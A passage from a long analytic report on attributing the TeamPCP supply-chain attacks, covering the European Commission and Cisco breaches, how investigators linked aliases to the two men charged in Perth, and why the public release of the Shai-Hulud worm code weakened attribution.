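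A single breach may therefore involve a contestant who steals a key, TeamPCP as the buyer, and a third party who uses it. The malware and its encryption key may help identify the thief, but analysts need evidence from the victim's systems, such as login addresses, tools and working hours, to identify the intruder. A key used within minutes of its theft has probably not been through a long sale. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026) warns that affiliated groups are likely to use the stolen credentials long after the original compromise, so a break-in months later could begin with a key that TeamPCP stole but involve nobody from the group.

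### The European Commission breach

In March 2026, intruders copied 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data from an Amazon cloud account that the European Commission used to host public websites. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, investigated the breach. The data concerned up to 71 clients of the hosting service, 42 of them within the Commission.

| Date | Event | Who was probably responsible |
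|---|---|---|
| 19 March | The Trivy malware stole a cloud key | TeamPCP |
| 19 March | Someone used the key, searched for more secrets and created another key | TeamPCP or a close partner |
| About 24 March | Someone copied the data | Unknown |
| 28 March | The data appeared on a leak site | ShinyHunters |

CERT-EU had high confidence that the intruders who breached the European Commission got in through the compromised version of Trivy, because the dates matched, the intruders were after cloud credentials, and the Commission had been running a malicious version of Trivy at the time. It relied on Aqua to attribute the Trivy attack to TeamPCP, and it didn't identify who copied the Commission's data. Early coverage nevertheless blamed TeamPCP for the whole breach. The Next Web's *Hackers breached the European Commission by poisoning the security tool* reported that CERT-EU had attributed the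 theft to the group.

Help Net Security's *Trivy supply chain attack enabled European Commission cloud breach* (2026) reported that the intruder's methods matched activity Wiz had linked to TeamPCP. It added that nobody yet knew whether ShinyHunters had received the access or only handled the extortion.

ShinyHunters was an obvious suspect because it published the Commission's data and claimed to have stolen it. In May, TeamPCP's leader also said ShinyHunters was responsible. He said that a ShinyHunters member in Vect's chat had asked to use stolen credentials in return for a share of the profits, then downloaded them and refused to pay. He said ShinyHunters used the credentials to copy the data and TeamPCP took no part. Pluto Security considers this the most likely explanation, but warns that the leader has a motive to shift blame. The company also calls the incident the "CERT-EU breach",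 although CERT-EU investigated it and the Commission was the victim.

The leader's story doesn't fit the start of the intrusion well. The attack on Trivy began in the early evening of 19 March (UTC), and CERT-EU found that someone used the Commission's key the same day. That left little more than six hours for the malware to steal the key, TeamPCP to share it, and ShinyHunters to try it. A rival already in the chat could have moved that fast, but TeamPCP or a partner such as xploitrs is more likely to have used the key first. The first user also created a new key, which they could have given to ShinyHunters later.

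The leader weakened his denial by mentioning TruffleHog, a tool for finding passwords and keys. He told Inside Darknet that its use in "the first campaign" was a "huge red flag" and complained that one of the "red teamers" had poor security habits. CERT-EU found that the intruder had run TruffleHog in the Commission's account. Anyone can download the tool, so the match is modest evidence, but the leader seems to have been criticising people who worked on TeamPCP's behalf.

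Google's account also supports his claim that TeamPCP and ShinyHunters worked together and then fell out. РБК-Україна and Infobae both report that TeamPCP brought in ShinyHunters to make money from the stolen data, and that ShinyHunters then turned against TeamPCP and gave Google the full chat logs. 24tv.ua's *Тайный агент Google раскрыл масштабную хакерскую сеть, проникнув в их ряды* says instead that the logs went to law enforcement.

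РБК-Україна, however, dates the split to April, after ShinyHunters had published the Commission's data. On that timeline, the two groups may still have been partners during the breach, and TeamPCP may have handed over the access willingly. The leader's version fits this timeline only if ShinyHunters cheated TeamPCP in March and the open break came later.

The Commission's cloud logs might settle the question. If the same addresses and software appear in the activity on 19 March and in the copying several days later, one intruder probably did both. A sudden change in either would suggest a handover. CERT-EU calls the intruder "the threat actor" throughout, but doesn't publish this comparison.

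The evidence supports high confidence that the breach began with the Trivy attack and that ShinyHunters had the data by 28 March. It supports moderate confidence that TeamPCP or a partner first used the key, and low confidence about who copied the data. The claim that TeamPCP had nothing to do with the copying depends on the word of the group's leader.

### The Cisco theft

The public evidence on the Cisco theft is thinner. Pluto Security, citing the SANS Internet Storm Center, reports that ShinyHunters used credentials harvested by TeamPCP to enter Cisco's development systems. The intruders copied more than 300 private code repositories, including AI products, unreleased software and code belonging to customers such as banks and US government agencies. ShinyHunters set a ransom deadline of 3 April. By June, Cisco hadn't publicly acknowledged any payment or negotiation.

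On 8 April the SANS Internet Storm Center included the theft in its series on TeamPCP's campaign. The headline called it "Trivy-linked", which describes where the access came from. ShinyHunters' ransom deadline is evidence that the gang was trying to profit from the code, but it could have demanded a ransom for code that someone else copied.

Pluto Security doesn't rely on TeamPCP's leader for this attribution, which is an advantage over the Commission case. But it cites no login records and nothing from Cisco comparable to CERT-EU's investigation. The evidence supports moderate confidence that ShinyHunters ran the extortion and low confidence that it carried out the intrusion.

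### Criminals as witnesses

TeamPCP's members know who invited whom and why a partnership ended, but they may know much less about what a buyer did with a key they sold. For example, TeamPCP's leader has firsthand knowledge of giving credentials to ShinyHunters, but he can only infer who copied the data from the Commission's account unless he was watching it.

It can also be unclear who is speaking. The leader told Inside Darknet that members could pass an alias to someone else after an arrest. In July the alleged leader told KrebsOnSecurity that he had stopped committing crimes for TeamPCP in March, just before the LiteLLM attack, and that at least one other person had taken over. Yet in the May interview, TeamPCP's leader said that the group was still going after very large companies and wouldn't stop soon. The July claim may be false, the alleged leader may have remained the spokesman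 after he stopped hacking, or someone else may have given the May interview.

He had good reason to say he stopped early, because that would distance him from the most damaging attacks. He also said he earned only about $20,000 from TeamPCP, but The Record reports that the charges against him include dealing with criminal proceeds worth $100,000 or more. Both figures could be right if he moved money for other people, and the charge is still an allegation.

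There is more evidence against the claim that TeamPCP leaves governments alone. Marshall said the malware may have compromised more than 1,000 organisations, including some in government. The malware collected credentials from whoever ran it, so the group couldn't spare governments at that stage, although it could have chosen not to extort them afterwards. Even that restraint would be new, since in July 2025 an account that KrebsOnSecurity links to the leader offered access to data stolen from South Africa's State Information Technology Agency.

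The leader's claim that a rival cheated him may be more credible than a boast because it gained him little prestige, and Google's account supports at least the falling-out. But the claim may also have been useful to him, since it shifted the blame for the Commission breach to ShinyHunters.

Box turtle and TeamPCP's leader both described CanisterWorm as joint work, but their agreement is weaker evidence because they were friends who talked every day and could have settled on that version. Box turtle's statements are a little more useful where they contradict other people's theories. According to Pluto Security, TeamPCP's leader said that the unnamed partner behind the Trivy access had also taught the group to exploit GitHub projects. Box turtle denied that the teacher was anyone from xploitrs, and said that TeamPCP had taught xploitrs. Pluto Security's best guess is that the partner was LAPSUS$,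 but it acknowledges that it has no concrete evidence.

Box turtle's claims about victims and money are harder to check. In May, box turtle posted a list of 171,466 files supposedly taken from the software company Dynatrace and promised to delete the files if someone gave enough money to charity. Pluto Security found that the names in the screenshots matched Dynatrace's naming conventions, but it had only low to medium confidence in the claim because box turtle was the only source. Box turtle said working with TeamPCP had brought in no money, but KrebsOnSecurity connects the handle to a broker selling data from several carmakers.

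TeamPCP's leader says that ShinyHunters mixed real messages with fabricated ones when it released chats to discredit the group. Google could check this for the period when its own analyst was in the chat, by comparing the logs ShinyHunters supplied with what the analyst saw. Any messages that appeared in both would be much harder to dismiss as fabricated.

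## From online aliases to arrested suspects

On 26 August 2026, five months after the compromise of Trivy, police in Perth charged two men over TeamPCP's attacks. The allegations are unproven. The public evidence about individual members comes from a Google analyst in the group's private chat, identifiers that hackers reused across criminal forums, and service providers' records.

Evidence about a group usually leads to an account or a machine. To name a person, investigators must identify who controlled it. To prove a crime, they must also show who was using it at the time. TeamPCP's members could pass an alias to someone else, so an alias doesn't always refer to the same person.

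### An analyst inside the chat

Austin Larsen of Google described the undercover operation to WIRED in September 2026, shortly before speaking at the security conference LABScon. *Google a avut un om sub acoperire în gruparea de hackeri* (Barbu, 2026) reported on 18 September that Google had also given the FBI leads about an alleged leader.

According to Хакер's *Специалист Google внедрился в хак-группу TeamPCP* (2026), a Mandiant analyst began building trust with a hacker before TeamPCP became well known. The group later recruited that hacker, which gave the analyst a way in. In March 2026, members added the analyst to a private chat called CanisterWorm.

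Reports disagree about how long the operation lasted. The Russian site SecurityLab says the analyst spent several weeks in the chat, 24tv.ua describes months of watching from inside, and РБК-Україна writes of years. Years can't be right, because the group appeared in late 2025. The other two figures are compatible if the months include the time spent gaining the hacker's trust. Larsen's reported claim that Mandiant watched TeamPCP from its first day also seems too strong, because the group was attacking exposed servers well before March. Infobae reports him saying that the surveillance began near the start of the campaign, which fits better if he meant the supply-chain attacks.

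From inside, the analyst reached a server where TeamPCP kept stolen passwords and tokens, though Larsen didn't explain how. The analyst also learned that a member had used AI to write an exploit for an unknown flaw that let an attacker bypass the second authentication step in a widely used login program. Хакер reports that Google's specialists got the exploit to work after some corrections and warned the developer, who fixed the flaw.

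A chat log of this kind can show what the person behind an alias knew and planned, often in that person's own words, but not who was typing. It may also contain messages from people only pretending to be criminals. Larsen once asked a former Australian police analyst, who was discussing ways to watch the group, to be careful because someone was already inside it. Without such warnings, two undercover observers could easily take each other for suspects.

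According to РБК-Україна, Google says its analyst only observed and took no part in attacks. A defence lawyer would want to check this against the full logs, because if the undercover analyst had encouraged a plan, it would be weaker evidence of a suspect's own intentions. The analyst's access ended after ShinyHunters leaked the chat to Google. TeamPCP moved its data to another server and expelled several people, including the analyst, apparently without realising who the analyst was.

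SC Media's *Google had undercover analyst inside TeamPCP hacking group*, a summary of Ars Technica's reporting, says the infiltration helped police identify two alleged members. The help seems to have been indirect. According to Infobae, the chat showed that one alias was especially active, and Google found the name behind it in other records.

### A trail of reused identifiers

By June 2026, KrebsOnSecurity had traced the forum names of TeamPCP's spokesman to Ruben Ian Thomson, one of the two men police later charged. It did so without access to that chat, and published its reasoning after the arrests.

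| Step | What connects the two ends | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Several forum names to one seller | The same contact ID for the messaging apps Tox or Session | Several people may share the messaging account |
| The seller to an email address | A forum's registration record | The record may be wrong, or the address may belong to someone else |
| The email address to an older forum account | A registration from 2022 with the same address | Same problem |
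| The older account to a home in Perth | Login addresses, one of which also hosted home file servers | Everyone in a home shares its internet connection |
| The home to one person | Reused passwords, similar aliases and profiles in Thomson's name | People share passwords, and anyone can type a name into a form |

The contact IDs are strong evidence because buyers use them to reach the seller. An impostor who advertised someone else's ID would send buyers to that person.

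The email links depend on leaked databases, which security companies collect and make searchable. These databases can contain mistakes, and some forums let people register with an address they don't own. But a hacker who planned to keep using an account would usually want a working email address, if only to recover a lost password.

The step from a home to a person is the weakest. KrebsOnSecurity used passive DNS, a historical record of which domain names pointed to which internet addresses, and found that one household's file servers had used one of the Perth addresses between 2022 and 2025. Internet providers often reassign addresses to other customers, but that is less of a problem here because the servers used this one for so long. The address still can't show which resident was using it, or whether it was a guest on the home's wireless network.

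KrebsOnSecurity followed a second trail from an email address in Thomson's name. A password that appeared in only a handful of leaked accounts led to other addresses and to criminal-forum accounts dating back to 2018. One of those addresses was used to register a GitHub account called XmasSnow, while the TeamPCP trail included a forum account called ChristmasSnow. A company connected to Thomson was called OPSEC Express, and the spokesman had used the name Express. According to a travel profile, Thomson's friends called him Ellis, and the spokesman had also used the name EllisD25.

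None of these resemblances is enough alone. For example, "EllisD" is a play on LSD that a stranger could easily have chosen too. The resemblances are harder to dismiss together, unless the investigator found them by searching through hundreds of names until some happened to match.

The published trail also contains an error that is almost certainly a misprint. One internet address begins with 110 when it first appears and with 10 later, though the remaining numbers are the same. Many private networks reuse addresses beginning with 10, so a match on one of them would not identify anyone. The same error in a leaked database could falsely link two unrelated people.

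### The DeadCatx3 account

A more direct clue doesn't depend on the household. In June 2025, someone registered as Ruben Thomson on HackerOne, a site that pays people for reporting software flaws, and chose the username Deadcatx3, one of TeamPCP's known aliases.

Anyone could have typed Thomson's name into the form, but someone trying to frame him would have had to do so five months before TeamPCP opened its Telegram channel, when the group was not yet publicly known. A reader of KrebsOnSecurity pointed out that the alias resembles "DCX3", a song by the Australian band Grinspoon whose title stands for "Dead Cat Three Times". Another Australian might have picked it independently.

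The security company Flare began with this alias in *Unmasking TeamPCP, King of Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2026), published the day after the arrests. Otto (2026) explains in *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* that Flare connected the GitHub name DeadCatx3 to the HackerOne account and to masscan.cloud, the domain that also appeared in the attacks on Ray. A password tied to a school email address then led to a Google account, a TikTok profile in Thomson's name and an old page on the gaming service Steam. The Steam page's picture of a cat in front of several monitors also appeared on a TeamPCP Telegram account.

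The picture would be good evidence if it were a private photograph that hardly anyone else had, but it would show little more than a shared taste in cat pictures if it had circulated online.

Flare assessed with high confidence that Thomson ran TeamPCP, and said it had confirmed its findings with law enforcement. The Australian police have publicly alleged only that he was a member and "principal participant". KrebsOnSecurity considers someone else the group's central figure. The evidence about DeadCatx3 mainly concerns who used an alias, and someone could have spoken for the group without directing it.

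The two investigations overlap. KrebsOnSecurity credits Flare for its picture of the HackerOne profile, so their agreement on that point counts as only one piece of evidence. Both also relied on leaked credentials, and an error in a shared database could have misled both.

In *How Brian Krebs doxxed TeamPCP*, a podcast interview with the site's author, Wilson (2026) treats the passive DNS match as the breakthrough. His introduction refers both to the alleged leader's "true identity" and to what Krebs "thinks" it is. In the interview, according to the transcript on ramimac.me, Wilson raises the connection between Thomson and the person Krebs interviewed as a separate matter to prove.

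A simple calculation shows why a single weak step matters so much. Suppose that a chain has five steps and each is 95% likely to be sound if the earlier ones are. The numbers are invented. The chance that the whole chain holds is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

If the step from a home to a person is only 60% likely to be sound, the result falls to:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.60 ≈ 0.49

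The investigator needs separate evidence that leads to the same person, such as the HackerOne account or a provider's records, because adding more steps can't repair such a chain.

### Records that a provider holds

Google found the most damaging publicly known evidence on its own service. Larsen used a leak from the criminal forum BreachForums and older archives to connect the active chat alias to a personal email address. РБК-Україна reports that the hackers automatically backed up stolen data to a Google Drive account linked to that address. Google passed this to the FBI, and investigators confirmed the suspect's identity after an official request. Infobae identifies the account's owner as Thomson.

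The Drive account connects an email address to the stolen files, not just to an alias as a forum record does. An impostor would have had little reason to put the files there, because that would have given the data to the account's owner. However, the group might have shared the account, and someone other than its owner might have set up the backups. Google's login and device records could help settle both questions.

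Such records are also easier to use in court than a database of leaked passwords, because the provider can explain how it created them and the defence can question that explanation. Leaked databases can help investigators identify which records to request.

In this case, Google employed the undercover analyst, held the Drive records and was a source for the FBI. LABScon's summary of Larsen's talk emphasises "provider-level disruption" and the value of attackers' mistakes. Disrupting a group can conflict with building a case against it, because cancelling a stolen key protects the key's owner but may also stop investigators from seeing who would have used it. With so many credentials exposed, there was strong reason to cancel them.

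Much less public evidence links the other defendant, Louis Michael Gaebler, to an online alias. KrebsOnSecurity connected him to pcpcasper, partly through videos that placed the alias's user in Western Australia and partly through an unnamed source close to the investigation. Western Australia has about three million people, so the videos narrow the search but don't identify him. Police may have better evidence that they haven't published.

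### South Africa or Perth?

For a time, the technical evidence pointed to South Africa. KrebsOnSecurity reports that the spokesman used four South African internet addresses on BreachForums over two months in 2025. Google had also traced TeamPCP's home and mobile connections to the country and concluded that the main operator was there during at least some attacks. In November 2025 the spokesman wrote on Telegram that some files were "in another country".

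Other records pointed to Perth. Nearly all the IP addresses behind the 2022 forum account belonged to internet providers there. An email account linked to Thomson had been used to review businesses in Western Australia over seven years, and he had registered companies in Australia since 2024. In *TeamPCP (UNC6780)*, KELA judges that the administrator of the group's Telegram channel was probably a native English speaker, which fits either place.

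The two sets of evidence can be reconciled. The spokesman claimed to split his time between two countries, and the travel profile described someone from Perth who was living abroad. The South African connections date mainly from 2025, while the ChristmasSnow logins are older. The simplest explanation is one person who moved between the countries, though two people sharing accounts would leave similar traces.

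Comparing border records with the account's connection locations could test whether Thomson shared it. If someone used the account from a South African home connection on a day when Thomson was in Perth, either another person was using it or he was sending his traffic through South Africa. If the locations matched his travels over many months, sharing would be much less likely. Google's finding was about where an operator was during certain attacks, so the Perth arrests don't disprove it.

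### The arrests and charges

Police began investigating after several security companies reported the group. Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026) reports that the Australian Federal Police, with the FBI and state police, arrested a 21-year-old from Cottesloe and a 23-year-old from Mandurah. Police didn't name them, but the national broadcaster ABC identified them as Thomson and Gaebler.

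| | Thomson | Gaebler |
|---|---|---|
| Number of charges | 8 | 6 |
| Computer offences | Unauthorised modification of data; possessing and supplying data for use in computer offences | The same kinds of offence |
| Other offences | Dealing with criminal proceeds of $100,000 or more; failing to obey an order to give police device passwords | None reported |
| Longest maximum for one charge | 20 years | 5 years |
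| Total of all maximum sentences | 56 years | 26 years |

The Record, which gives the totals, notes that people often serve sentences for several offences at the same time. Хакер reported in August that investigators were still working out how much cryptocurrency the men had allegedly received.

The published charges concern what each man allegedly did with data, money and passwords. None is for leading or belonging to TeamPCP, although РБК-Україна writes that police charged the men with leading it. Prosecutors could prove the password charge without linking Thomson to TeamPCP, by showing that a valid order existed and that he didn't comply.

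The men were due in Perth Magistrates Court on 27 August. KrebsOnSecurity, citing ABC, reported that the court refused Thomson bail and that Gaebler's lawyer didn't request it. Both were to remain in custody until a hearing on 18 September. On 21 September, Infobae still described them as facing 14 charges.

US federal prosecutors in the Northern District of California have brought a separate case. The Justice Department announced it on 27 August in *Australian Man Indicted For “TeamPCP” Cyberattacks On Software Supply Chain* (2026), whose title refers to one unnamed man. To try someone in custody in Australia, US prosecutors would normally have to seek his extradition. An indictment "merely alleges" that crimes took place, and defendants are innocent unless proven guilty, as the U.S. Secret Service (2019) noted when it announced an unrelated hacking case.

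### Did the leader stop before LiteLLM?

The alleged leader says he stopped just before the LiteLLM attack and that someone else took over. Even if true, his claim wouldn't apply to the Trivy attack or the start of CanisterWorm a few days earlier.

KELA found that TeamPCP's Telegram channel was active from November 2025 to March 2026, which fits a change of leadership around then. But the group also posted on X, so it may only have changed platforms.

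The May interview is more awkward for him. Pluto Security attributes it to an operator called "T", the name the arrested spokesman used on the Cybercats chat server, according to KrebsOnSecurity. In ramimac.me's *TeamPCP Interview Transcript*, the speaker discusses selling code from about 4,000 GitHub repositories for $50,000 and says, "we are here for money, and as quickly as possible". It is still uncertain who gave that interview. But about two weeks before the arrests, the alleged leader told KrebsOnSecurity that he was ready to leave crime behind, which suggests he had not stopped in March, unless he meant crimes unconnected to TeamPCP.

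A court would need evidence of what he did from 24 March onwards. His devices might contain LiteLLM's stolen publishing token, the private key that decrypted it, or drafts of the malicious release. Logs from PyPI, from the company that registered litellm.cloud and from his internet provider might show whether he was connected when someone uploaded the malware. Payments he received after March could help, though they may have been for earlier work.

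If the court found that someone else uploaded the malware, it might still have to decide whether the defendant had knowingly helped. Giving the uploader a token would be very different from being in a chat while others planned the attack. Press reports don't give a victim and date for each Australian charge, so it isn't clear that any charge depends on the LiteLLM attack.

### High confidence and reasonable doubt

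Flare expressed "high confidence" in its judgment about whether a particular man ran TeamPCP. A criminal court must decide whether the prosecution has proved every element of each charge "beyond reasonable doubt", including what the defendant did and what he knew or intended. It must consider the charges separately, so strong evidence that Thomson used an alias wouldn't by itself prove that he changed data on a particular victim's system.

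Analysts can use a leaked password, an anonymous source or a criminal's boast as evidence, and they can revise their conclusions later. In court, however, the defence can challenge whether evidence is genuine and whether the law allows its use. Its lawyers could ask how Google's analyst got into the credential server, or whether ShinyHunters altered the chat logs before handing them over. If the court excluded the logs, prosecutors might still have the Drive files and the seized devices.

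Attributing malware to a group also leaves open which people released it. In an advisory published by IC3, its internet-crime centre, the FBI attributes CanisterWorm, the credential stealer SANDCLOCK and the Mini Shai-Hulud worm to TeamPCP. Companies can use that attribution to look for infections. To convict someone of releasing one of these programs, prosecutors would have to show that the person released it or helped whoever did.

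An acquittal would not show that the analysts had identified the wrong group, or even the wrong man, because the evidence might just have been too weak to prove a particular charge. Likewise, a conviction based on Thomson's possession of stolen data in 2026 would not settle whether he ran TeamPCP, who broke into Trivy in February, or whether anyone in the group was hijacking servers in 2020.

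## Shai-Hulud and its copies: attribution when the code is public

*Shai-Hulud hackers* (Cluley, 2026), published after police charged the two men in Perth, describes TeamPCP as best known for Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through open-source packages. Several worms go by that name. TeamPCP released the source code of one in May 2026 and offered a prize for using it. It is still unknown who wrote the original, which appeared in September 2025, or who is behind several later versions.

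### The worms of 2025

In late August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a software build tool. The malware collected credentials and posted them in public GitHub repositories with "s1ngularity" in their names, so the incident is known as the s1ngularity attack. Shai-Hulud, named after the sandworms in *Dune*, followed in September. Akamai explains that it first stole an npm publishing token, then looked for more packages to infect. Help Net Security reports that it compromised more than 180 packages, posted stolen secrets on GitHub and made victims' private repositories public.

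According to Eriksen's *Shai Hulud 2.0*, a second version began spreading at 23:36 UTC on 23 November, when the attackers released a malicious code-editor extension under the AsyncAPI project's name. During the attack they renamed their GitHub account to UnknownWonderer1. GitHub's login records for the account might help identify them, though the name does not.

Eriksen wrote after the Perth arrests that there were "absolutely no indications" that TeamPCP was behind s1ngularity or the original Shai-Hulud, and that "we may never know" who was. That lack of evidence doesn't clear the group. TeamPCP's operators were probably hijacking Ray clusters in the same months, but so were their rivals, and criminal activity in September 2025 is a very weak reason to suspect anyone of writing a particular worm.

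The 2025 worm also left investigators less to work with than TeamPCP's later one. SC World's *TeamPCP releases 'vibe coded' Shai-Hulud source code, issues challenge* compares the two. The original searched for secrets with TruffleHog and sent them only to GitHub, in an encoding that anyone could reverse. TeamPCP's version doesn't use TruffleHog, also sends data to the group's own server, and encrypts what it posts on GitHub so that only the holder of the private key can read it. The original author could have made all these changes while improving the program, so they don't prove that someone new took over. But because anyone could read the secrets stolen in 2025, a later break-in using one of them can't be traced to the worm's author.

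### How TeamPCP came to be credited with the original

Eriksen's explanation is that TeamPCP cloned the worm, and reports then began to credit the group with all the Shai-Hulud attacks. Help Net Security's article on the arrests mentions that others had attributed the September 2025 worm to TeamPCP, then quotes Eriksen's denial. KrebsOnSecurity's *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (2026) describes Shai-Hulud as the worm that made the group famous and doesn't separate the 2025 attacks from the later ones.

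Version numbers probably added to the confusion, because in ordinary software they usually mean that one team wrote every version. Here, analysts assigned the numbers to describe a family of code. Dataminr calls the code released in May 2026 Shai-Hulud 3.0, while the consultancy NCC Group, according to SecurityBrief US, counts Mini Shai-Hulud as the fourth generation.

The timing may also have misled people, since TeamPCP opened its Telegram channel six days before the November worm. In May 2026, box turtle of the partner group xploitrs wrote that "shai hulud was teampcp". Pluto Security takes "shai hulud" to mean the 2026 worm, which was in the news at the time. Without that context, the message looks like an insider confirming that TeamPCP wrote the original.

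### TanStack and Mistral AI

Mini Shai-Hulud first appeared in April 2026, in packages related to the software company SAP. Its largest wave began on 11 May with TanStack, a collection of libraries for building web applications. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, the attackers hijacked legitimate release pipelines and published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages. One of those packages is downloaded more than 12 million times a week. The wave also affected packages tied to the French AI company Mistral AI, the automation company UiPath and the search project OpenSearch.

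NCC Group counted more than 170 infected npm packages and two on PyPI, in about 404 malicious versions. The known damage at AI companies was limited. Phoenix Security lists two employees' devices affected at OpenAI and one developer's device at Mistral AI, where the attackers also tried to extort $25,000.

The early case for attributing the attack to TeamPCP rested on resemblance. Semgrep's *Children of Shai-Hulud* (2026), written the day after the attack, called the malware a likely successor to the earlier Mini Shai-Hulud because it used *Dune*-themed command channels and the same family of ciphers, and spread in roughly the same way. These similarities connect one piece of code to another. TeamPCP had itself taken the *Dune* theme from the 2025 malware, whose creators are unknown.

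The servers are better evidence. Expel's *Mini Shai Hulud* lists api.masscan.cloud among the worm's domains, and only someone who controlled TeamPCP's domain, masscan.cloud, could have set up that subdomain. Expel also lists the server 83.142.209.194, which is in a range that Phoenix Security says TeamPCP prepared in November 2025 and then left idle. The FBI's July notice on TeamPCP lists that server and two others from the range, but the FBI took its indicators from Unit 42, so its list shouldn't count as a separate finding.

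Someone published the worm's source code the next day under the title "A Gift from TeamPCP". Until then, outsiders had only the finished malware, whose code had been scrambled to make it hard to read. The person who released the source must have written it, received it from the author or stolen it. TeamPCP also claimed the breach at Mistral AI, and TechNadu's *First Shai-Hulud Worm Clones Emerge in NPM Supply Chain* reports that Mistral announced it had been affected through TanStack. The announcement supports the claim about how the attackers got in, but not the claim about who they were.

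NCC Group attributes Mini Shai-Hulud to TeamPCP with high confidence, and that seems right for the TanStack wave. An impostor would have needed TeamPCP's domain and unpublished code, and would have been sending the proceeds to TeamPCP.

### A worm anyone could use

Dataminr dates the release to 12 May, when the code appeared in two GitHub repositories. The malware archive VX Underground then shared a copy, and a clone of the criminal forum BreachForums announced the contest with TeamPCP. *TeamPCP and BreachForums Launch $1,000 Contest for Supply Chain Attacks* (Gooding, 2026) lists the rules. Entrants had to use Shai-Hulud, submit their forum names and offer "reasonable proof" of access. They could combine small compromises to raise their score, so an entrant who could not compromise a well-known package could still compete by infecting many obscure ones.

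A match with TeamPCP's code had been a reason to suspect TeamPCP, but now all entrants had to use that code. By that Friday, the company OX Security had seen no attacks that used the released code. Two days later, on 17 May, it reported one of the first copycats, whose malware left the message "A Mini Sha1-Hulud has Appeared", with the digit 1 in place of an i.

SecurityWeek suggests that TeamPCP released the worm's code to hide its own attacks among those of copycats. Münch, a security executive quoted in a Dark Reading article that Blizine (2026) republished, adds that the worm had lost its value as a private weapon once defenders had documented it. TeamPCP therefore gave up little and gained recruits, publicity and cover.

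Another commentator in that article claims that every server set up by a contestant would still send credentials to TeamPCP. The released code did use TeamPCP's servers by default, so a contestant who left the defaults unchanged would have sent stolen credentials to the group. But anyone with the source could replace the server address and the encryption key, and TeamPCP would then get nothing unless the contestant chose to sell the credentials.

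### Which evidence lost its value

The release affected some kinds of evidence far more than others.

| Evidence | Before the release | After the release |
|---|---|---|
| Code, file names and methods | A link to TeamPCP, or to someone who had taken its malware apart | A link to anyone who downloaded the source |
| TeamPCP's server address or public key in the malware | TeamPCP was probably behind the attack | TeamPCP could receive or read the data, but a copycat may have kept the default settings |
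| Commands sent from TeamPCP's server | The sender controlled the server | The same |
| Use of secrets that only the private key could unlock | The user had the key, or got the secrets from someone who did | The same |
| Account and login records held by npm, GitHub or a hosting company | Which account acted, when and from where | The same |

A shared public key is therefore weaker evidence than it was in March, when a copycat had no reason to keep it.

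Analysts recognise known malware by its hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. SecurityWeek, citing the monitoring company Datadog, explains that the released program scrambles its text with a new random passphrase each time someone builds it. Two builds from identical source therefore have different hashes, so a new hash doesn't suggest a new group. An old hash in a new attack means that someone reused the same finished file instead of rebuilding the worm.

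The contest entries may also help with attribution, because entrants had to give the organisers a forum name and proof that they had broken into something. Investigators who obtained the entries could link attacks to aliases that cannot be found in the malware, but they would still have to check whether anyone had claimed another entrant's work.

### AntV and the GitHub breach

The next attacks were harder to attribute because they came a week after the release. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that someone took over a maintainer's account for AntV, a family of charting packages, and published 639 malicious versions within an hour. At about the same time, attackers compromised Nx Console, a code-editor extension for Nx, the tool attackers had abused in the s1ngularity attack. A GitHub developer installed the poisoned extension, and the attackers reached the company's internal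 code. Pluto Security dates the AntV and Nx Console attacks to 18 and 19 May and the GitHub breach to 20 May.

The shared target, Nx, is weak evidence that the GitHub breach and the s1ngularity attack are connected. Nx is popular with the developers whose credentials these attackers want, and the 2025 attack had shown everyone that it was worth targeting.

TeamPCP claimed to have at least 3,800 of GitHub's repositories. In an interview, a speaker using the group's name offered about 4,000 for sale, but both numbers come from the group and so count as one claim. Around the same time, the account of xploitrs, TeamPCP's partner, announced that it would give the proceeds to charity. KrebsOnSecurity does more than report the claim and attributes the malware in the extension to TeamPCP. GitHub is unusually well placed to check this because it was the victim and its own logs would record the stolen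 account's activity. On the public evidence, TeamPCP was likely responsible for the breach (moderate confidence).

The case for attributing AntV to TeamPCP is weaker. AntV came six days after the release, a poor match for the routine the group's leader described, which was to wait about half a month between waves while the publicity died down. Pluto Security nonetheless treats AntV as TeamPCP's work and says the timing fits. Its other example is the gap before the Miasma worm, which it attributes to a different group. It also gives that gap as 17 days, although 12 May to 1 June is 20.

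Breached.company's *TeamPCP Open-Sources Shai-Hulud Worm* (2026) instead attributes more than 600 malicious packages to copycats by 19 May. That figure may count the 639 AntV versions as packages, in which case the two accounts disagree about the same attack. The worm's public key and server address would help with attribution, particularly if they differed from the defaults in the released code and matched those in the Nx Console malware. Until someone publishes that comparison, the AntV wave belongs in the Shai-Hulud family but cannot be firmly attributed to TeamPCP.

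### Miasma: a separate group or a new name?

On 1 June 2026, a worm called Miasma infected 32 npm packages belonging to Red Hat's cloud services. Cloudsmith reports that the attack began with a Red Hat employee's GitHub account. Another 57 npm packages followed on 4 June, and a wave called Hades hit PyPI on 6 and 7 June.

Pluto Security lists Miasma's operators as a separate group from TeamPCP, and NCC Group calls Miasma and Hades derivative campaigns. The FBI's notice of 2 July, however, includes Miasma under "Malware Deployed by TeamPCP", and Help Net Security names Red Hat among TeamPCP's alleged victims. Nobody disputes that Miasma derives from Mini Shai-Hulud. But TeamPCP's source code had been public for almost three weeks by 1 June, so we can't tell who ran Miasma from its origin alone.

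Pluto's main evidence is a sentence Miasma's operators wrote when they published their source code on 8 June: "In the spirit of TeamPCP open-sourcing Shai-Hulud, we're giving back too." This implies that the writers weren't TeamPCP, but TeamPCP members could also have written it to escape a name that the police were investigating. The accounts that posted the code also provide little evidence of who the operators are. SafeDep's *Inside the Miasma Software Supply Chain Attack Toolkit* judges that most of the repositories probably came from developers' compromised accounts.

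Miasma's names come from Greek mythology, whereas TeamPCP's came from *Dune* and the *Zelda* games. Pluto takes this difference as a sign of a different group, while Cloudsmith writes that "the attackers" had traded one theme for another. A theme is easy to change, so it is weak evidence for either view.

Pluto also points out that, according to notes in the source code, the parts for stealing secrets from Microsoft's and Google's clouds had never worked. It considers such notes out of keeping with TeamPCP's experience. That overrates TeamPCP, which once released its CanisterWorm with a line of test text in place of its backdoor. Eriksen describes the group as "not especially sophisticated" and thinks its real strength was putting other people's ideas to use quickly.

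#### The public keys
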